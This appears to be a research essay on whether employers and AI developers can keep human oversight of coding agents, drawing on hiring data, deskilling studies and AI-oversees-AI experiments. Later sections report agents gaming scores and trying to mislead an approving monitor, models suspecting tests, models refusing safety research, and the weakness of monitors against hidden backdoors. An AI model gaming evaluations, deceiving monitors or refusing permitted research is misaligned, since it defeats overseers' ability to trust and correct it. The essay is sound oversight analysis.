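Each session with the agent required less human involvement over time. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Anthropic could not tell whether total oversight rose or fell, because its samples showed the mix of work but not the amount.

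Anthropic's survey of its staff wasn't anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to respond. It dates from when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were the most capable models available. It covers how existing staff worked, not whom Anthropic was recruiting, so it can't show whether the company wanted more overseers.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers set limits for the agent in advance, planned with it, occasionally watched it work and reviewed its output afterwards. Most gave agents fairly small tasks, so their habits may not carry over to agents that work alone for days.

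### Demand for each of the six tasks

The skill of specifying what the agent should do shows the broadest growth. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers kept files of standing instructions, drafted plans with the agent and broke large jobs into pieces small enough to test. One developer wrote out the crucial part of the code when the agent kept misunderstanding. Developers struggled to judge how much detail to give, because agents could miss requirements that a colleague would take for granted. The slight rise in project management skills in job advertisements fits this pattern. At Anthropic, though, design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of sessions with the coding agent in six months, so agents were already helping with this work.

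Reviewing took up more of the interviewed engineers' attention than any other oversight task. After asking an agent to fix one problem, developers felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Some read every line of code going into an existing system but let agents "run wild" on prototypes. They also took shortcuts, such as skimming summaries or trusting the agent where they lacked the knowledge to check it. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Employers therefore appear to need more review than they are getting, but they may accept less careful reviews instead of hiring more reviewers.

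There is little sign of rising demand for live monitoring. The developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched an agent work, partly because small tasks finished quickly. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), which followed developers through 33 software issues, some watched the agent as a substitute for reviewing its work later. After 23% of prompts, they did not further check the changes or the agent's explanations. Longer tasks would make live monitoring more useful but harder for a person to sustain.

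Developers are doing more testing, but mostly ordinary software testing. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that five of the professionals observed tested their code more systematically when they used agents, and one had the agent write tests for every change. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured what the product manager or designer wanted. That would move demand from code reviewers to test designers. None of these interviews or observations measures demand for auditing the models themselves, which is the strongest candidate for a new task.

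The evidence on diagnosis is mixed. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, developers debugged or tested by hand in 21 of the 33 issues but wrote code by hand in only 14, so people did the checking and diagnosis themselves more often than the writing. At Anthropic, however, debugging was already the most common daily use of Claude, and 55% of those surveyed used it for this every day. People may still be diagnosing the agents' own failures, but ordinary debugging no longer looks like a growing source of work for them.

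Developers seem to be moving from making small corrections to specifying the task more fully. Some developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found it hard to redirect an agent that had gone wrong, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. The decline in software skills listed in job advertisements also suggests less demand for people to write patches, although it predates most use of agents. These studies don't cover decisions to retrain a model, which few engineers outside companies that develop AI ever make.

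### Skill bias, new tasks or neither

The shift in hiring from juniors to experienced people fits skill-biased technical change, but only in relative terms. Experienced workers have kept their jobs while young people have found fewer openings. However, base pay has not changed to match, and German managers who expect to hire fewer experienced people outnumber those who expect to hire more. Remote work may also explain part of the shift.

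Engineers' daily work provides stronger evidence of new tasks than hiring does. Writing standing instructions for an agent and working out why it didn't follow them are tasks that hardly existed before 2023. But engineers have taken them on within their existing jobs, and neither job advertisements nor employment records show a new occupation forming. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks don't need new job titles, so employment data can neither confirm nor rule out their prediction.

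The view that checking is scarce fits the interviews best, because reviewers have more to read and save time by reading less carefully. This view fits the hiring data less well, because a real shortage should eventually lead employers to recruit more reviewers or pay them more. Employers may not feel the shortage yet if missed faults take months to appear, or if automated checks are already making up for it.

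For now, the most plausible explanation is that employers are getting more oversight by changing what their existing engineers do. This can work quickly because those engineers learned to judge code by writing it. It will be harder to sustain if employers keep hiring fewer junior engineers and those they hire write little code.

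## Whether people learn to check work by doing it

An AI developer could give agents all its coding, and train or hire checkers when it needed them, if engineers could learn to judge code from a course or recover that skill within a few weeks. But if the skill comes mainly from doing the work and fades without it, the developer has to keep people in practice long before anything goes wrong. Experiments with programmers show how people acquire the skill, and studies in medicine and aviation offer some evidence about how they keep it.

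### Learning a library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 people who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept counting while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. A random half had access to a chat assistant that could write complete solutions to both tasks.

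Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, work out what code did and explain the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code. They left out writing code, since a programmer can easily look up the syntax.

The group with AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group without it, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and people without AI did better at every level of experience. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

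The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Both groups had read code during the tasks, but the typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Some of those errors came from misusing Trio, so fixing them required understanding how it worked. People seem to have learned what they practised, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown.

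They also watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
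| Began with questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, as well as the group without AI did, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. Using AI therefore didn't always prevent learning. But people chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. The groups are also tiny. The result in the last row is still worrying for oversight, because an engineer who asks one agent to find the faults in another's code is working in much the same way.

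The writer Tom Smykowski, quoted in InfoQ (2026), argues that the experiment shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. He is right, so the experiment can't show whether experienced reviewers get worse at checking familiar code. But staff at AI developers constantly have to learn new systems, so slower learning would still matter. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, since agents need less human involvement, but they did not test any. They also gave the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered later.

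Other experiments have found both gains and losses in later unaided performance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The review also describes trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI improved performance at the time but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The people who gained most in Contractor and Reyes's trial had asked for explanations, while the harm in the other trials was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. This matches Shen and Tamkin's pattern, but people in all these studies chose their own approach. A stronger test would randomly assign some people an assistant that offers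 only hints.

### What happened to experienced doctors

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system was on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked with and without it.

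*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

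Bainbridge's argument would predict this result, but the before-and-after study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so it can't separate lost skill from other changes. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, and their new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Detection also fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest, which would be expected if their earlier results had been unusually good by chance.

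The results with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with the unaided performance of doctors whose skills AI had already weakened. But a change in patients or in the pace of work could have lowered detection both with and without AI. After adjustment, the difference between AI-assisted examinations and those before AI was introduced was not statistically significant.

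Even if AI caused the decline, lack of practice probably doesn't explain it. The doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average and still performed almost half of their examinations without AI. They more plausibly began to search less actively because they were used to an alert. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect over-reliance, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was helping. This habit might disappear quickly once the AI is gone, whereas lost knowledge would take longer to rebuild.

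In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have moved their effort to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses.

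### The 2026 studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
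| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Afterwards, their detection rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between individual doctors. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly at any point. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often after the AI period than before it, five found them more often, and two stayed about the same.

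The two results may be compatible. Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the difference is not just a disagreement between rival teams.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill, however. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group was also still gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss.

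*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a Japanese study of 53 doctors who performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving and the others showed no significant change, which also seems reassuring. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors working without AI found more of the large and advanced growths, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention towards trivial growths. Although this concerns how people work with AI rather than whether they lose skill, it matters for testing reviewers, because a test that counts every bug equally could miss a decline in their ability to find the dangerous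 ones.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI in medical diagnosis and concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, which can't show how large or lasting the harm is. The colonoscopy studies are evidence that doctors' performance without AI can change within months, but they are weaker evidence that expertise disappears.

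### Which skills pilots kept

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Gan and Gan summarise 2014 simulator research by Casner and colleagues, who found that pilots relying on automation kept their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. An earlier review by Arthur and colleagues, covering many kinds of work, found that unused skills faded faster in tasks that depended on thinking or accuracy than in physical ones. Overseeing an AI agent involves almost no physical skill, so these findings suggest that the skills it needs fade relatively quickly without practice.

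Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) measured how well 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or the time since flight school. If the same is true of software, an engineer who wrote code for ten years before agents arrived may no longer be able to diagnose a fault without help, and recent practice may matter more than those ten years. But pilots who often fly by hand may differ from other pilots in other ways, so we can't tell from this correlation how much additional practice would help.

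### Whether training can replace the work

People may be able to keep the skill without doing all the old work. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that medical simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Deliberate practice means working repeatedly on one skill, with feedback. Ordinary work often provides poor feedback, because a reviewer who misses a fault may never find out. In training, a trainer who planted the fault can reveal it immediately.

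This is good evidence that a developer could teach engineers to find familiar kinds of fault without having them write all the code, but it doesn't address Bainbridge's objection that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. An engineer fixing the export button might happen to notice an unrelated weakness in the login code that an exercise about the button would probably leave out.

AI might also provide some of the practice. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners who used a purpose-built practice environment gained 0.56 standard deviations more immediate knowledge than those who used an ordinary AI assistant (confidence interval 0.10 to 1.05). Their advantage over learners taught by an AI model could be due to chance. The study measured immediate learning, so it can't show whether such practice maintains a skill for months.

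General instruction about AI seems less promising, because people may know that a model can be wrong without being able to recognise a particular mistake. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's incorrect advice.

People told to practise without AI may use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it, as did about 25% in a second pilot with stricter warnings. The participants were paid crowd workers with little reason to care about learning, so engineers might comply more often. Still, a developer that only asks its staff to practise without AI may get less unaided practice than it expects.

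Hiring can replace training only while other employers are still giving juniors the work that produces skilled checkers.

### How far this applies to the six oversight tasks

Colonoscopy most resembles live monitoring, because in both a person watches a stream of images or events for something uncommon while software raises alerts. The Polish result, if AI caused it, suggests that people could become less watchful within months even if they still do some monitoring unaided. The Norwegian result offers some hope that they would recover.

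Reviewing code is less similar, because the code doesn't change during the review and a reviewer can reread it, run it or ask a colleague. Reviewers also keep reading code after agents take over writing it, and reading was the skill that AI affected least in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. But deciding whether a change is correct also takes debugging skill and an understanding of the system, and reading more code may not be enough to develop them.

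The evidence of risk is strongest for diagnosis. Pilots' thinking skills faded more than their manual skills, and the programmers who encountered fewer errors did worst at finding them. Engineers may also face a problem that pilots mostly don't. The software they oversee can change every week, so they could fall behind even if they forget nothing.

Lost skill probably matters less for small corrections, because a programmer can look up forgotten syntax and test a patch before using it. Decisions about retraining a model require judgement about an entire system and come up too rarely to resemble landing an aircraft or examining a patient, so the evidence hardly applies to them.

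None of these studies closely matches the work of specifying what an agent should do or designing tests and audits. The doctors did not decide what counted as an adenoma, and the pilots did not choose which instruments to trust in a new kind of aircraft. The programmers' lower scores on conceptual questions are a reason for concern, because people need those concepts to judge whether a design makes sense, but the scores don't show that someone who has never written much code would specify a product badly.

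### A study that could settle the question

Gan and Gan propose giving an automated checker to software teams in random order, so that teams still waiting for it serve as a comparison. Researchers would test every reviewer beforehand, record how much practice and training each one gets, and periodically remove the checker and ask reviewers to find planted errors. Comparing teams on the same date would separate the checker's effect from other changes over time, a separation Budzyń and colleagues could not make. Randomly assigning extra training as well would show whether it can replace the lost practice.

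Such a study would have to be large or long, because one period's loss of skill in Gan and Gan's example is less than half the standard error of a test on 200 changes. If everyone lost skill at the same rate, researchers would need roughly 150 reviewers with the checker and 150 without it for an 80% chance of detecting one period's loss. After five periods, the loss would be almost four times as large, and 11 reviewers in each group might be enough. Real reviewers and teams would vary, so a real study would probably need more reviewers in both cases.

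The study should also retrain people and record how long they take to recover the skill, to show whether a developer can wait to train people until it needs them. It should do the same with new engineers who have reviewed agents' code but written little themselves, because learning a skill for the first time may take much longer than regaining it. If both groups reached the required standard within a week, the developer could safely wait. If experienced engineers recovered in a week but newcomers needed a year, the developer could let its current staff's skills decline, but it would have to start training their successors now.

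## Whether AI systems can do the overseeing

A developer has less reason to keep its engineers in practice if AI systems can oversee agents without them. By late 2026, models could correct some faults in other models better than experienced researchers had. But most models did little better than chance when researchers asked them which safety projects were worth doing.

### Correcting a model

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten known failures out of small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. This work is part of retraining, which had looked like one of the last tasks that developers would automate.

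Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the research literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip and get a score, which it shared with the other four. The score drew on three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test cases. For each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed:

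closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. An agent therefore couldn't score well by fixing one kind of deception and ignoring the rest.

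For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool that simulates difficult situations to provoke bad behaviour. The retrained models did better than the originals in almost every audit, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their methods covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

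Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The researchers had one attempt and no chance to improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points too high by chance. The unseen benchmark and the Petri audits are stronger evidence that the methods work, regardless of what the researchers might have achieved with more time.

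Human ideas didn't help the agents either. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. People contributed earlier by choosing the ten failures and the benchmarks for measuring them. Chen and colleagues list as a weakness of the approach that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. So people still had to decide what needed correcting in a model, but they no longer had to work out how to correct it.

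### Choosing what is worth doing

Specifying what an agent should do takes judgement about goals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the scores that researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same winner 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same winner 60% of the time, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance.

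With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the test can't rank the models, and even Fable 5 might be no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although both were among the leading models on general tests of agent ability, so skill at carrying out work evidently doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement.

People aren't especially consistent either. The researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions, and even their confident preferences afterwards agreed only 68% of the time. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because the researchers saw a clear difference. For an ordinary pair of proposals, there may be no expert consensus for a model to match. In such cases, a developer needs somebody with the authority to choose, and that person's taste may not be measurably better than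 anyone else's.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the work that human research communities went on to publish. Models were better at finding the directions people were pursuing than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. A product manager could face the same problem with an agent's plan for a new feature, which may read well but describe something that won't work.

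### Reviewing code

Automated tools are good at finding crashes, but logic bugs are harder to find because the program keeps running normally while breaking a rule, often an unwritten one. For example, an export button might send one customer's conversation to another. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a test of four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, in which the simplest methods worked best. If this holds more widely, a developer may not need specialists to build elaborate tools before getting useful reviews from a model.

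Leading developers already let models review some code that no person has read. In the experiment on correcting models, one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code for each training method before the method could run and rejected any that broke the rules. Another copy checked that the code matched the agent's written description. The agents produced 1,601 methods, more than people could have checked by rerunning them. But a mistake would have spoiled an experiment on a small model, not a service with customers. Google's engineers were still approving AI-written changes to code that reaches the public in April 2026.

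Developers also use models to search for faults in deployed code. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe one of the company's software kits in mathematical form. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes, some for timing faults that are hard to find by reading the code. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but note that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct.

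Automating the search for faults can leave people with more work sorting them and deciding what to do, as a backlog in open-source software suggests. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) describes how outside security firms check the flaws that Claude finds in this software and then notify maintainers, who now receive more reports than they used to. In November the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on the dashboard and another 4,866 that maintainers had received, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A developer may have less of a backlog, because it has more staff than most open-source projects and can ask agents to write the fixes.

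### Proving code correct instead of reading it

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. In formal verification, somebody states mathematically what a program must do, then writes a proof that it does, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. It doesn't matter if an agent writes nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

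Until recently, writing formal proofs for ordinary software took too long. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need about 90 working years to get through them, but a proof checker can verify them without anyone reading them.

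People do need to read the statement of what Claude proved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check from each of 239 places where a test feeds data into a library. The guarantee holds for inputs under 64 megabytes and for a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. While writing the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

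The team generated these specifications automatically from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on random inputs. This was possible because "it doesn't crash" means much the same thing for every program.

The leaking export button doesn't crash, so a proof of this kind wouldn't catch it. The team would need to state a rule such as "every message in the exported file belongs to the account that requested it". But this rule would stop customers from exporting conversations they share with colleagues, and it leaves open what a company's administrator may export. Someone who knows the product has to settle these questions before a proof is useful.

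Some developers of verified software already find this the hardest part. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the main human bottleneck was writing definitions that people could audit, and that most of the time went into revising Claude's definitions until they were readable. Tolmach and Klaus also think the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling because proofs have become easier to produce. Their employer works in formal verification, so has an interest in this being true, but Succinct's experience supports them.

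In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show that people who check only whether a proof passed can miss how little it proved. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs together with proofs. On a benchmark of simple programming tasks, the verification software accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no formal guarantee about their results, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a requirement defined in the specification. For most of them, verification showed little more than that the program was well formed and would eventually stop.

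Vempaty and colleagues caution that the earlier system wasn't designed to prove more than this, and that a promise can be meaningful without naming a separate requirement. They then tested their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a named requirement. On two benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result of at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes verification.

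A reviewer reading that program would see the mistake at once, but someone who trusted the word "verified" would miss it. Proofs can replace much code review, but only if people read the specification as sceptically as they used to read the code. A developer that relies on proofs will need fewer people who can check code and more who can read a formal definition and notice what it leaves out.

### Testing and auditing models

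Petri can already simulate situations that an auditor would otherwise set up by hand, and developers can run it thousands of times. People still decide which behaviours it should look for. They also have to withhold some tests from the agents that retrain models, because a test is no longer an independent check once an agent has trained a model to pass it.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They confirmed no cases of sabotage. However, two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in the research, and a model that refuses can't do an auditor's job even if it is honest.

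The UK AI Security Institute, where the study originated, found in December 2026 that models often suspect they are being tested, so good behaviour in an audit is weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use. Auditors therefore need to make tests look like real work, which requires knowing that work well enough to reproduce its untidy files, vague requests and irrelevant details. For their larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more aware of tests, because an agent could otherwise have raised its score by teaching the model to behave well only in audits.

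OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Someone has to decide how much good results show, and this part of auditing depends most on judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that giving this work to agents is risky even if they are honest. The agents' research and overall assessment of a model's safety could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and the developer would then release the next model with false confidence. This is an argument, not an experimental finding, but it is consistent with the models' poor results at judging proposals.

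### Monitoring agents and explaining what they did

Agents are more useful for monitoring when they can read everything another agent did. After each of their experiments, Chen and colleagues used a model to scan the full record of every agent's work, including its written reasoning, for signs of cheating. The records were too long to read at once, so the model read them in parts. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspicious record in full.

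Of the 1,601 records, 39 contained confirmed cheating. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a better score by chance, in 10 it had imitated a benchmark in its training data, and in 8 it had tried to mislead the model that approved its code. Some agents did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three in its group, after a lucky resubmission.

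Nobody knows how much cheating the monitor missed. If it caught 60% of cases, there were about 65 cases in all. The monitoring also took place after the fact, when a false alarm does little harm and nobody needs to stop an agent mid-task. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

That also made the failures easy to diagnose. One agent wrote in its reasoning that resubmitting was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", so its motive was on record. An engineer would find it much harder to diagnose the failure of an agent that gave a false reason or none. Claude fixed hundreds of bugs while writing proofs, which suggests that machines now do most of the diagnosis of ordinary faults where a failed test or proof can confirm the answer.

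Diagnosis also depends on developers keeping the right records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Of these, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or activity logs needed to reproduce a run. Developers can read their own logs, so this gap mostly affects outside auditors, who could inspect an agent's code without being able to tell why it reached a particular result.

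### Whether AI checkers make the same mistakes

How much a second AI checker adds depends on how far it shares the first one's blind spots. Suppose each of two checkers misses a share m of errors, and ρ measures how closely their misses are related, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are uncorrelated, 4% of errors get past both. That rises to 12% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and to 20% if it is 1, in which case the second checker catches nothing the first missed.

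*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers of hundreds of models and finds that they overlap substantially. Models from the same family often fail alike, but a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, also gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors. A developer therefore can't assume that a checker from another company will make independent errors, and the overlap may grow as models improve.

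Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

The models in both studies are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes the same pattern. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

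Having a person check the questions on which several models disagree may work better than letting the models vote. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of questions, so they can't have all agreed on a wrong answer more often than that. If a developer sent every disagreement to a person who knew the correct answer, no more than 1.6% of answers would still be wrong. The amount of human review would depend on how often the models disagreed, and the reviewer would need to know the subject well enough to overrule a confident majority.

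Models can also favour their own work. Epoch AI graded six recent models on tasks drawn from its staff's work and found in November 2026 that the models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent might therefore choose its own repair of the export button over an engineer's better one. Asking a different model to judge would help only if that model didn't share the agent's preferences, and Goel and colleagues' results give some reason to think it would share them.

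Oversight is also difficult when the agent is more capable than its overseer. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) tested weaker models overseeing stronger ones in four games and measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A gap of 400 points means the stronger chess player would expect to score about 10 points out of 11. At that gap, even with models of intermediate strength as stepping stones, the paper estimated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in a debate and 10% of the time when the overseer was looking for a backdoor hidden in code. The estimated success rates fell further as the gap grew.

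Those were games between now-outdated models. Chen and colleagues later tried something closer to a developer's real problem by having Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and brought the early Opus model's score in a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

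This is encouraging for developers that want to use each model to correct the next. But Sonnet was working to improve the score on that same audit, so the result may overstate how much the model's behaviour improved elsewhere. The two models also had similar scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities (156 and 158), so the experiment doesn't contradict Engels and colleagues' finding that oversight gets harder as the capability gap widens.

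### How quickly the work is moving

Proof-writing moved to machines within two years. When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described an agent that could complete many complex steps of a proof but still needed a human "project manager". By October 2026, Claude was proving properties of software libraries by the hundred. Much of ordinary debugging has moved to machines at a similar pace, as has the search for training methods to fix failures that people know how to measure.

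Reviewing and monitoring are less automated. Models can search far more code and activity logs than people can, and in low-risk experiments they can also decide what to approve. People still confirm and prioritise serious findings and take responsibility for releases. In auditing, machines now do much of the testing but less of the deciding about which failures to look for or how much weight to give a good result. Specification is the least automated. Models can draft a plan or a formal definition, but in August 2026 they were still worse than experienced researchers at choosing between proposals.

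When people can measure a failure, agents can find a promising correction within hours of getting a test for it, so the slowest step may now be noticing the failure and building the test. Developers may also automate part of the test building. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, though people would still have to recognise that the behaviour was a failure.

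## Whether law requires human overseers

The law may require a developer to keep people on a task that an AI model does better and more cheaply. Neither economic model allows for this, because in both, cost and productivity determine who does the work. If a law reserved code review for people, they would still do it at $50 a check even when an AI model could do it for $1. Such laws could also create the minimum human share of evaluation that Gan assumes.

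The effect on skill depends on what the law requires. It might require only that somebody be present, or that the person show every year that they can still find a fault.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

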